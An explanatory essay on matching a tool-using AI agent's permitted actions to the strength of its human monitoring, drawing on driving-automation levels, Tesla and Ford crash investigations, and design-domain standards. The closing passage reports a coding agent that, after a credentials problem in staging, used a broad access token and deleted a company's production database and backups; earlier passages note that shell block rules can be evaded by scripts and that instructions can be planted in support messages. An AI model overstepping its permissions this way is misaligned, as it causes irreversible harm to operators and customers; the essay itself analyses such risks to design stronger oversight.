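# Matching an AI agent's permitted actions to the strength of its human monitoring

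## The question and the ideas it borrows from driving and aviation

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts on outside systems through tools such as a shell, a browser, email or a payment service. A company that deploys one must decide what the agent may do and who will monitor it. Most companies make these decisions separately. Whether they should formally tie an agent's permissions to its human monitoring is an open question, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from people who work on cars and airliners.

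Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database. It can read every table, rewrite slow queries, and delete records the company no longer needs. It runs 500 commands a week, and one in 5,000 would destroy data the company wants to keep. Running the agent unmonitored would be reckless, because it would destroy such data about five times a year. If an administrator reads each command before it runs and stops 95% of the destructive ones, the same model with the same permissions would destroy data about once every four years, which a company with good backups might reasonably accept.

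An agent's action scope is everything it has permission to do (which tools it can use, on which data, with what limits, in what conditions). Human monitoring means that people watch the agent's actions and can stop or correct them. Monitoring strength, m, is the share of harmful actions that monitoring stops before the harm is done. In the example, the expected losses per week are 500 × 1/5,000 × (1 − m), where m is 0.95 while the administrator reads every command and 0 once she goes home. Late in a long afternoon, after four hundred harmless commands in a row, m is somewhere in between, and she probably doesn't know its value. The formula also simplifies by treating all losses as equally bad and all harmful commands as equally easy to spot. In practice, a command that drops a whole table is much easier to spot than a query that quietly changes the wrong rows.

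### How an agent acts, and where a person can step in

A language model alone only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the model from the harness, which is the software that supplies its instructions, tools and credentials, and from the environment, which is whatever the actions change. Suppose someone asks the database agent to speed up a slow report. The model writes a call that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command to list the largest tables. The harness checks the call against the agent's permissions, runs it, and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes that the job is finished.

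The harness therefore sets an agent's permissions. Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model may have broad credentials while a model that reasons well may have no authority to act. A company cannot infer an agent's action scope from the quality of its model.

The harness is also where people can intervene. An approval prompt shows a person one proposed action and pauses the agent until they allow or refuse it. A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions run freely, which need approval and which the harness blocks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has several. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets it edit files in its working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A bypass mode removes nearly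 all the prompts and checks. A separate setting, the sandbox, limits what a command can reach once it runs, whatever the mode.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that developers who must approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away, and that some bypass the checks as a result. In response, Anthropic made the automated check the starting mode for most subscribers in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan, so many coding sessions now begin with no person reading each command.

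### Watching an agent and being able to stop it

Someone can watch an agent all day and be unable to prevent anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for measures that operate before or during the agent's work and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that either belong to policy and governance or come after the event, and that aim to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. An administrator who reads the agent's log every morning exercises oversight. She may find that a table was deleted, restore it from backup and tighten the permissions, but her m for that table was zero because she couldn't have prevented the deletion. She has control if she can refuse the command before it runs.

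Manheim and Homewood add that oversight prevents harm only through control. An alarm that flags an odd command at two in the morning doesn't protect a database unless a person or software can halt the session.

Even a working stop button is weak evidence about m. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the machine has already computed may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". Some evidence supports this warning. In an Anthropic study, paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

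### The driving levels

Well before anyone sold language-model agents, carmakers had to divide a task between a machine and a person whose attention wanders. Their shared vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society first issued in 2014. It defines six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for agents because the person's job changes so much between them.

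| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Who takes over when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road and the system all the time, and corrects | The driver, often without any warning |
| 3 | Drives, within its domain | May stop watching, but must respond when the system calls | The driver, on request |
| 4 | Drives, within its domain | Nothing, while the system is on | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop |

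*Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the levels more plainly, with "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

SAE International says that a Level 3 driver is only receptive and does not monitor at all. It explains "receptive" with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice going off without having been watching it. The same distinction applies to people overseeing agents. An administrator who reads every command as it comes is close to a Level 2 driver. If she works on something else and answers when a prompt appears, she is only receptive, and however alert she is, she can stop only the harmful actions that the harness prompts her about.

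Two details in the SAE document matter for matching scope to monitoring. The levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does, so someone who ignores the road under Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. A level therefore does not measure m. SAE International also expects systems at Levels 3 and 4 to enforce the limits of their own domain, but does not expect this at Level 2, where safety depends most on the person. US investigators criticised that gap in Tesla's Autopilot.

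The comparison with cars is imperfect. A moving car cannot wait for its driver, so a Level 3 system must alert the driver early enough to take over, whereas a database agent can usually hold a command for a few days. But a driver who looks up sees the road itself, while a person monitoring an agent sees text about a system, often more than anyone can read. A ruinous command may also differ from a routine one by a single word.

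### Domain, intended functionality and mode

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which engineers design an automated system to operate. SAE International gives the example of a driverless truck that carries parts from one seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a set route and only in daylight. All the conditions must hold at once. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher, advises carmakers that state an ODD to show that the vehicle is safe inside the conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot show enough safety, Hawkins suggests in *Defining the operating environment* that they consider narrowing the domain further. A system's fallback state is the safe condition it enters when it leaves its domain or loses its monitor. For the database agent, the domain might be a test copy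 of the data, or the live data with a backup less than a day old, and the fallback state might be read-only access.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It is the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022); a different standard covers broken components. A functional insufficiency is a limit in the system's specification or performance that can lead to harm without any component failing. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. Suppose the database agent treats every table whose name begins with "test" as disposable. If it meets a table of customers' medical test results, it will delete the data even though no component has failed. ISO 21448 includes misuse that designers could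 reasonably foresee, which on a natural reading covers a supervisor who approves prompts unread. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so instructions that an attacker plants in a web page for the agent to read would need separate treatment.

Mode confusion is a person's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, and so about who is responsible for what. The problem is old in airline cockpits, where a flight-management computer can change mode without a direct command from the pilots, who may then expect the aircraft to do something other than what it does. In cars, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, extend the term to drivers who know the mode but mistake their own role in it, such as those who recognise Level 2 but don't realise they must still supervise. A developer has the same problem if she is waiting for an agent to ask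 before it deletes anything, unaware that a colleague has switched it to auto mode, in which it may not ask.

### The question, and four answers to it

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat the tools an agent can use and the involvement of its user as things that can be set separately. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop constantly to ask for guidance. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which in order of increasing autonomy is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and they regard the grade as a design choice developers can make at any given level of capability. If that is right, someone has to make a rule to keep an agent's tools matched to its user's involvement.

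A formal tie would be a rule that states in advance which actions the agent may take at each measured value of m, and that narrows the action scope when m falls. Driving practice comes close to this. SAE International describes each driving feature by a "usage specification", which pairs a level with an ODD, and so pairs the person's role with the permitted conditions. But the role is only the expected one, and SAE International states that its document imposes no requirements. Some software also partly implements such a tie. When a developer runs Anthropic's Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, it refuses any call that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for the approval beforehand. That rule depends on whether anyone is there to answer, which is a much cruder measure than how well they watch.

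Four answers compete, though a company could combine them.

The formal tie between permitted actions and monitoring lets the agent do more when measured monitoring is strong and less when it is weak. The harm that gets through is the harm attempted multiplied by 1 − m, where m is the share of attempted harm that monitoring stops, so a limit on scope that ignores m does not determine how much harm will get through. Zhu and Cai similarly advise widening scope only where evidence supports, among other things, failure detection, safe recovery and calibrated human control.

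Others would decide what an agent may do based only on the risk of the action. Engineers can work out before the agent starts what a command could destroy and whether anyone could restore it, while a person's attention changes by the hour and is hard to measure. Anthropic leans toward this view for the most serious cases, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with the automated check running.

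An agent might also earn wider scope through a good record, as a new employee does. Thousands of logged actions with few errors are direct evidence of how well this agent does this work, and an agent that rarely makes mistakes leaves little for a monitor to catch. An outside body could vouch for such an agent's behaviour through the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose.

Finally, a company can replace live monitoring with limits fixed in advance, such as a login that does not let the database agent delete anything and a cap on the rows it may change. Software applies these limits consistently to every command, at machine speed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise and which engineers control with preset limits.

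## What driver-assistance crashes show about mismatched scope and monitoring

Drivers of Level 2 cars supervise a machine much as the database administrator does, and some have failed with fatal results. US investigators have recovered detailed records of what the car did, where the driver was looking and what the carmaker's software allowed. These records are the best field evidence that people come to harm when a system can operate widely and the checks on its supervisor are weak. They are weaker evidence that formally tying the system's permitted scope to the strength of those checks would have helped, because no carmaker in these cases had more than a rudimentary version of such a rule.

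### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, which combined automatic steering within the lane with cruise control that adjusted to the car ahead. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and the car did not brake. The driver did not brake either, although he could have seen the truck in time to act, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

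Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was for fully attentive drivers on highways with entry and exit ramps. The NTSB calls such instructions soft constraints, in contrast to hard constraints, which the software enforces. Tesla's software could identify the type of road from map data, but it let drivers use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were adequate. Autopilot ran on the Williston road even though the road had ordinary junctions.

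Autopilot checked attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, a driver could go one to five minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's last trip and detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, and he always responded before the warnings escalated to a second chime, which was enough to keep Autopilot running. The NTSB concluded that steering force is a poor measure of engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

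In September 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify the restriction. The restriction and the monitoring were separate requests, so a carmaker could comply with both without making the permitted conditions depend on how attentive the driver was.

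Progress on the restriction has been slow. By then Tesla had shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. It had also begun to disable automatic steering after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But the type of road affected only the timing of the warnings, and drivers could still start Autopilot on roads that the manual ruled out. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB again listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system among the contributing causes. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an undated overview, marks only one of the Williston requests about restricting use as closed. That request was only for two trade associations to tell their members about the issue.

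### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes from an investigation that the agency closed in April 2024. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the other 467, 145 happened on wet or slippery roads, where Tesla advised against using the system, and 111 happened after drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without noticing. In the remaining 211, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path.

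For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only 8. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators examined the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

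NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. It judged Tesla an outlier and concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Part of the weakness was that when a Tesla driver tried to make a small steering correction by hand, the wheel resisted and then the automatic steering switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and resumed afterwards. NHTSA thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the car too much, and that the steering design could discourage them from taking part in the driving at all. If the design does have that effect, a monitor's attentiveness depends partly on how the system responds when the monitor intervenes.

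### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the changes Tesla made to Autopilot as a remedy. The updated cars checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and, off highways, as they approached traffic lights and other traffic controls. Some models showed larger warnings. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if it repeatedly had to cut them off for inattention. An optional setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, to reduce confusion about which functions were on.

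Tesla's safeguards partly resemble a formal link between what Autopilot may do and how closely the driver monitors it. They required more attention from drivers where Autopilot was not designed to be used, and a driver who repeatedly failed the checks was suspended from using it. But Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to highways, and it could suspend drivers only for failures the car could detect.

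On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal and none with reported injuries. NHTSA told Tesla that when NHTSA engineers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between old and updated cars in when the warnings began. Drivers could also turn off the single-pull setting, even while driving. Twenty crashes among some two million cars show that the update did not end such crashes, but without the miles driven, they don't show whether it made them rarer.

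By January 2026 almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when the cabin camera is obstructed or when drivers wear hats or sunglasses to defeat it. The videos suggest that some drivers can still satisfy the monitor without watching the road, but they are poor evidence of how often drivers sleep, and some may show Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that NHTSA is investigating separately.

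### Ford's BlueCruise

In early 2024, two drivers using the hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. The system had appeared to avoid the weaknesses that investigators found at Williston, because its hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, at up to 80 mph, and a camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the monitoring failed.

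The camera software issued an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five consecutive seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only 4% of the time and never receive an alert.

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, came close to this pattern. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen when he hit a Honda that had stopped in his lane. The road was lit and straight, and he had a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

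In Philadelphia eight days later, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image shows her holding what looks like a phone between her face and the road, and the software could not tell whether a driver was looking at a phone there or at the traffic. At about 3 a.m., she was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ford allowed hands-free driving in work zones as long as the lanes stayed open and wide enough. A feature that adapts the car's speed to the posted limit was optional, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

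The NTSB also describes a limitation that few drivers could have known about. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, because at long range it could mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Ford said it would not expect emergency braking to respond to a stationary car either, in conditions like those of the two crashes. Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. At the speeds where the system was least able to respond to a stopped car, Ford relied almost entirely on the driver, whose attention it checked with a timer that a glance could reset.

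The NTSB asked Ford to warn drivers after repeated short distractions as well as single long ones, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would, among other things, base maximum speeds on what the whole system can do. At the same meeting, the NTSB closed three of its Williston requests, about recording and reporting crash data, because it found the government's response unacceptable. It replaced them with a new request about data recording.

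### Why limiting the domain was not enough

Limiting a system's operating domain reduces how often it meets a dangerous situation, but does not make the supervisor more likely to handle one. Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways, which keeps drivers away from most crossing traffic, such as the truck at Williston. But vehicles still stop on highways, and a driver looking at a phone is no more likely to notice a stopped vehicle there than on a country road.

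A well-chosen domain may even lower m, because people look less carefully when they expect nothing to happen. The NTSB cites an experiment in which participants watched brief clips of driving, only 1% of which contained a sudden hazard, and missed obvious hazards in 57% of trials. In a separate experiment, where half the scenes contained a hazard, participants reached 80% accuracy with clips of less than half a second. The comparison is rough because the designs differ, but it fits the San Antonio crash, where light traffic late in the evening gave the driver little reason to expect a stopped car.

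This complicates the idea of replacing live monitoring with fixed limits. Such limits work if they remove the dangerous action altogether. BlueCruise's limits removed some dangers but left the rest to a person, so Ford still needed good monitoring for those.

The crashes also show a problem with formally tying permissions to monitoring. If Ford had made hands-free driving depend on the software's judgement of the driver's attention, the rule might have suspended the mode at the two alerts in San Antonio. But it would have permitted the mode in the last five seconds before the crash, when the software judged the driver attentive. Such a rule depends on measuring m accurately, and a poor measure might be worse than none if a company uses it to justify wider permissions.

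### How much the crash evidence can bear

Nobody knows Autopilot's crash rate per mile. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or similar protection, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. NHTSA therefore examined the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long each hazard was visible, instead of relying on crash rates.

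That is a reasonable way to find a defect, but it can't give a value for m, because crash records omit trips on which an attentive driver corrected the car or an inattentive one was lucky. NHTSA also didn't give comparable figures for people driving without assistance, who also hit things in plain view. Its comparison with other manufacturers is more informative, but Tesla's cars had weak attention checks, resistant steering and a misleading name, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

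Other mistakes, by the drivers and by other people, also contributed to the crashes. At Williston the truck driver failed to give way. The NTSB estimates that the Philadelphia driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard for impairment. She was also speeding. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view along the road, instead of about five. She might have crashed in any car, but drunk and speeding drivers are foreseeable, and Ford's software allowed her speed.

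The San Antonio crash is harder to blame on other causes. Police found no sign that the driver was drunk, and the car had no mechanical defect. Investigators thought he understood the system and its limits. The witness ahead of him saw the Honda and changed lanes. The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation for his failure to avoid it. The monitor alerted him twice in the last half-minute before the crash, then classified him as attentive for the final five seconds.

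Assistance may also prevent crashes, which would not appear in these files. After Williston, NHTSA tested Tesla's emergency braking on a track and found that it avoided most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to crossing traffic. The agency found no defect in the braking design at that time. Christopher Hart, an NTSB member, added to the board's report that automation might eventually save tens of thousands of lives a year. If strict limits drove people back to unassisted driving, some could die as a result. But emergency braking does not need automatic steering, so a carmaker could keep much of this benefit while restricting Autopilot. The evidence is fairly good that wide scope and weak monitoring are dangerous together. It does not show how much safety a carmaker would gain by strengthening the monitoring or narrowing the scope, or whether adjusting one to the other would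 work better than improving both.

### From drivers to people who supervise agents

An approval prompt has the same weakness as Tesla's steering sensor, because a developer can click "allow" without reading the request, just as a driver can nudge the wheel without watching the road. A company that counts answered prompts as monitoring is repeating Tesla's mistake, although measuring whether developers are paying attention to an agent is difficult. The difference between soft and hard constraints also applies to agents. Telling staff to use an agent only on test data is a soft constraint, like a warning in a car's manual, while giving the agent a login that cannot reach live data enforces that limit.

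Rare hazards are probably a bigger problem when people monitor agents. In the database agent example, one command in 5,000 is destructive, fifty times rarer than the hazards in the experiment where people missed 57% of them. Reading commands is a different task from watching a road, so that rate doesn't carry over to agents, but there is little reason to expect people to become more vigilant as hazards become rarer.

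The time pressure of driving applies less to AI agents, because a harness can hold a command until someone has read it. In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, and the ability to pause would matter a great deal in cases like those. In the other 59, drivers had at least five seconds and did not use them. A pause would have helped those drivers only if it also made them look, and people can click through an approval prompt without reading the command. Agents that run without prompts lose the advantage of a pause, because they can finish a harmful sequence of commands before anyone has opened the log.

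A car also has one driver, who risks injury. One person may supervise a dozen agents, and several people may share an agent while each assumes that another is reading its prompts. A carmaker can almost treat monitoring strength as a property of the driver, but for a company using agents, it also depends on how many other things the supervisor is watching. Drivers looked away even though their own lives depended on watching, so an administrator who could lose only some records is unlikely to be more attentive by instinct.

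The harm differs most, because nobody can undo a fatal crash but a company can often restore a deleted table. For data with a fresh backup, the company might sensibly accept an m that would be intolerable on a highway. A payment to a fraudster or a leak of medical records is closer to the highway case, because the company may be unable to reverse it. The people at risk may also have had no part in the decision. All three people killed in the BlueCruise crashes were driving other vehicles, and customers whose records an agent leaks will rarely have had a say in its permissions.

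## Describing the domain in which the agent may act

Before a company can tie an agent's permissions to its monitoring, it has to specify those permissions precisely enough for software to check them. Engineers who write operational design domains for vehicles face the same task, and much of their method carries over to agents. But an agent's domain is harder to describe because the agent acts through language and code, which allow far more kinds of action than a road does.

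### How engineers write a vehicle's domain

The operating conditions in SAE International's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the definition leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" unexplained, so two engineering teams can read it differently. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at suppliers and carmakers. All accepted SAE's definition and said that the industry had no standard format for an ODD. They also said that people did not always make clear which statements about a system's surroundings were only assumptions.

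ISO (2023) has since published ISO 34503, a format that sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and network connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

ISO also separates the conditions a system is designed for from those it may meet. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where a company will deploy the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set around it now. If engineers design a shuttle for dry streets and a city runs it through the winter, the target domain is wider than the ODD, and on a snowy morning the current domain is outside the ODD. According to ISO, no practical ODD covers everything a target domain can contain. Developers therefore need an objective boundary for the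 ODD, tests on both sides of it, and a fallback manoeuvre for a vehicle that crosses it. The standard does not cover how the vehicle should monitor these conditions.

Shakeri defines the ODD mathematically. Attributes A₁ to Aₙ describe the world, and each has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values, D₁ × … × Dₙ. A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the set of combinations that make every statement true. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, and at up to 60 km/h. Speed can take infinitely many values, so these three statements cover infinitely many situations. Software monitors the ODD by filling in the current values and checking whether every statement is still true.

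Engineers must also decide whether a specification allows conditions it does not mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that does not mention road type allows every type of road. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, prefer a restrictive definition, which includes only what it names. They write the ISO attributes as a configuration file that rejects invalid entries. In their example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and an engineer cannot finish the file without stating whether traffic drives on the left or the right. They also recommend recording every change to the file, the reason for it, and who approved it.

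Since April 2025, engineers have had a shared machine-readable standard, OpenODD, from the industry body ASAM (2025). It lets them write rules that include or exclude conditions, and translate those rules between formats. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that turns such rules into logical formulas, so that a solver can check a situation against them. In its example, a parking assistant may operate in curved parking areas longer than 12 metres, but not on a surface with puddles or snow if the location is on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. Given a snow-covered area on the shoulder, the solver correctly reports that it lies outside the domain.

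But a solver checks only the rules that engineers wrote. The same rules allow snow anywhere else, and they allow ice even on the shoulder, because the exclusion doesn't mention ice. A list of exclusions covers only the hazards somebody thought of, which is a good reason to make an agent's domain restrictive.

### Khlaaf's proposal for AI systems in general

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) beyond vehicles. She criticised audits that examine a model's general properties without stating its intended use. She considers the risk of a general-purpose model "intractable" to assess without a stated ODD, because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements,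 not a generic vehicle for every purpose.

The database agent's error rate of one destructive command in 5,000 applies only to that agent doing database work. If the company also lets the agent send email, nobody knows the new error rate or how much harm a typical error would do. The value of m is also specific to database work, because an administrator who stops 95% of destructive database commands may stop a far smaller share of harmful emails. A company that has not stated the domain therefore has no reliable figures for the agent's risk or the strength of its monitoring.

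"Intractable" is still a little strong, because a company could log a month of ordinary use and count the errors without writing any envelope. But the error count would stay accurate only while staff gave the agent the same kinds of work, so it would depend on an unwritten envelope.

Khlaaf describes an AI system's domain in five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including the exact role of any "human in the loop"
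- the vector, which is the part of the system through which harm arises
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

Assessors fill in all five fields for each hazard. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The entry lists human health, the end user, training data, race and data, with missed cancers as a possible effect.

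These categories help people find hazards, but most are too broad to serve as limits. A program can decide whether a command touches a particular table, but no program can reliably decide whether the command belongs to "health".

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues come closer to checkable limits for agents built on language models. Their domain covers physical conditions, what the sensors can perceive, context such as time of day and access restrictions, authorisation, and social constraints such as privacy. In their example, software stops a care robot from entering a room during a clinical procedure.

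They also separate whether an agent may act at all from its "autonomy envelope", which consists of its level of autonomy, its permitted tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions get worse. This is close to a formal tie between permitted actions and monitoring, but the envelope depends on an estimate of the state of the world, not on how well anyone is monitoring the agent.

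### A domain for the database agent

A vehicle's ODD mainly describes its surroundings, because every car steers, accelerates and brakes. Tools vary between agents, so an agent's domain must also list its actions. The table below describes the database agent's whole action scope, including both its surroundings and its actions. The table is restrictive, meaning the agent may not do anything unlisted. The numbers are illustrative.

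| Attribute | Condition for deleting records | How software tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and arguments | The agent calls the tool that deletes records by ID. Its only other tools read rows and try out a query | The tool is on the list, and its arguments are a table name and a list of IDs |
| Data | The call touches only the customer, order and delivery tables | Every table in the call is on the list |
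| Account | The agent uses its own login, which has no administrator rights | The login's name and rights match a stored copy |
| Environment | Deletions run on the production server, and trial queries only on the test copy | The server's identity matches the one listed for the tool |
| Rate and spending | At most 150 commands, 1,000 deleted rows and $20 of computing a day, and 200 deleted rows per command | Counters that the agent cannot change are below their limits |
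| Reversibility | A backup less than a day old exists, and the agent's login cannot reach it | The backup's timestamp and access list |
| People affected | At most 50 customers, none with an order in the past seven years or a legal hold | A count of customer IDs, the order dates and the hold field |
| Untrusted text | The agent has not read text by outsiders, such as support messages, in this session | A marker that the harness sets when a tool returns such text |
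| Time of day | Between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on a working day | The server's clock and the company calendar |
| Person on duty | A named administrator has signed in to the approval screen and is supervising no other agent | The duty roster and the sign-in record |

All ten conditions must hold at once. Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday the agent asks to delete 120 old records belonging to 40 customers. The administrator has signed in and the counters are low, but last night's backup failed, so the newest backup is 38 hours old. The harness blocks the deletion and the agent falls back to read-only access, without anyone having to judge whether the records matter.

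Several rows depend on details that are easy to get wrong. The deletion tool accepts only IDs because software can count them in advance, while a free-form command might delete every record that matches some condition. The environment test relies on the server's identity because names can mislead, as when an agent treats medical test results as test data. The row on untrusted text addresses the risk that an outsider could plant an instruction in a support message. It prevents a deletion in the same session, though it doesn't prevent the agent from following the instruction.

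Only the last row is about monitoring, and it is weak because it establishes that an administrator is present, but she may have signed in and then started on something else. Formally tying the agent's permitted actions to monitoring would mean replacing this row with a condition on m, or letting m determine the limits in the other rows.

Driving systems offer a precedent for having more than one set of limits. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted engineers to describe a second domain, outside the ODD, where a system performs less well but is still safe. A company could similarly switch the agent to a smaller table that allows only reading and trial queries when the administrator goes home.

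### Why "may use the shell" is not a limit

The table does not include a shell, the text interface through which a person or an agent can start almost any program on a computer. If a company's rule allows the agent to use the shell, the agent can do whatever the installed programs can do with any credentials it can reach. It might delete files, send messages or change settings at a cloud provider. Like an ODD that allowed a car to use its steering wheel, the rule specifies a tool without limiting what the agent does with it.

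Blocking particular commands helps only a little. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes settings for Claude Code that allow every shell command except three variants of one that deletes files in bulk. The post notes that this leaves databases, messaging services and cloud accounts unprotected. Claude Code's shell rules match the text of a command. An example in Anthropic's documentation allows an agent to save changes to code but blocks the usual command for uploading them. A script could still upload them with a command whose text the rule doesn't match.

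According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks rules that block an action before rules that require a person's approval or allow the action, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad prohibition. But a prohibition still applies only to the commands it matches, so it can miss similar commands.

Teaching slides from UT Austin separate two questions that a rule about the shell combines: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The operating system can limit which files and network connections the agent can use, and these limits hold even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. The University of Vermont tells Claude Code users that the sandbox's file limits cover shell commands and every program those commands start. With limits like these, a company can reasonably include a shell in a domain, provided that the table lists the folders, network addresses and credentials the shell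 can reach.

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials there, then used an access token with broad rights to send a single command to the company's hosting provider.

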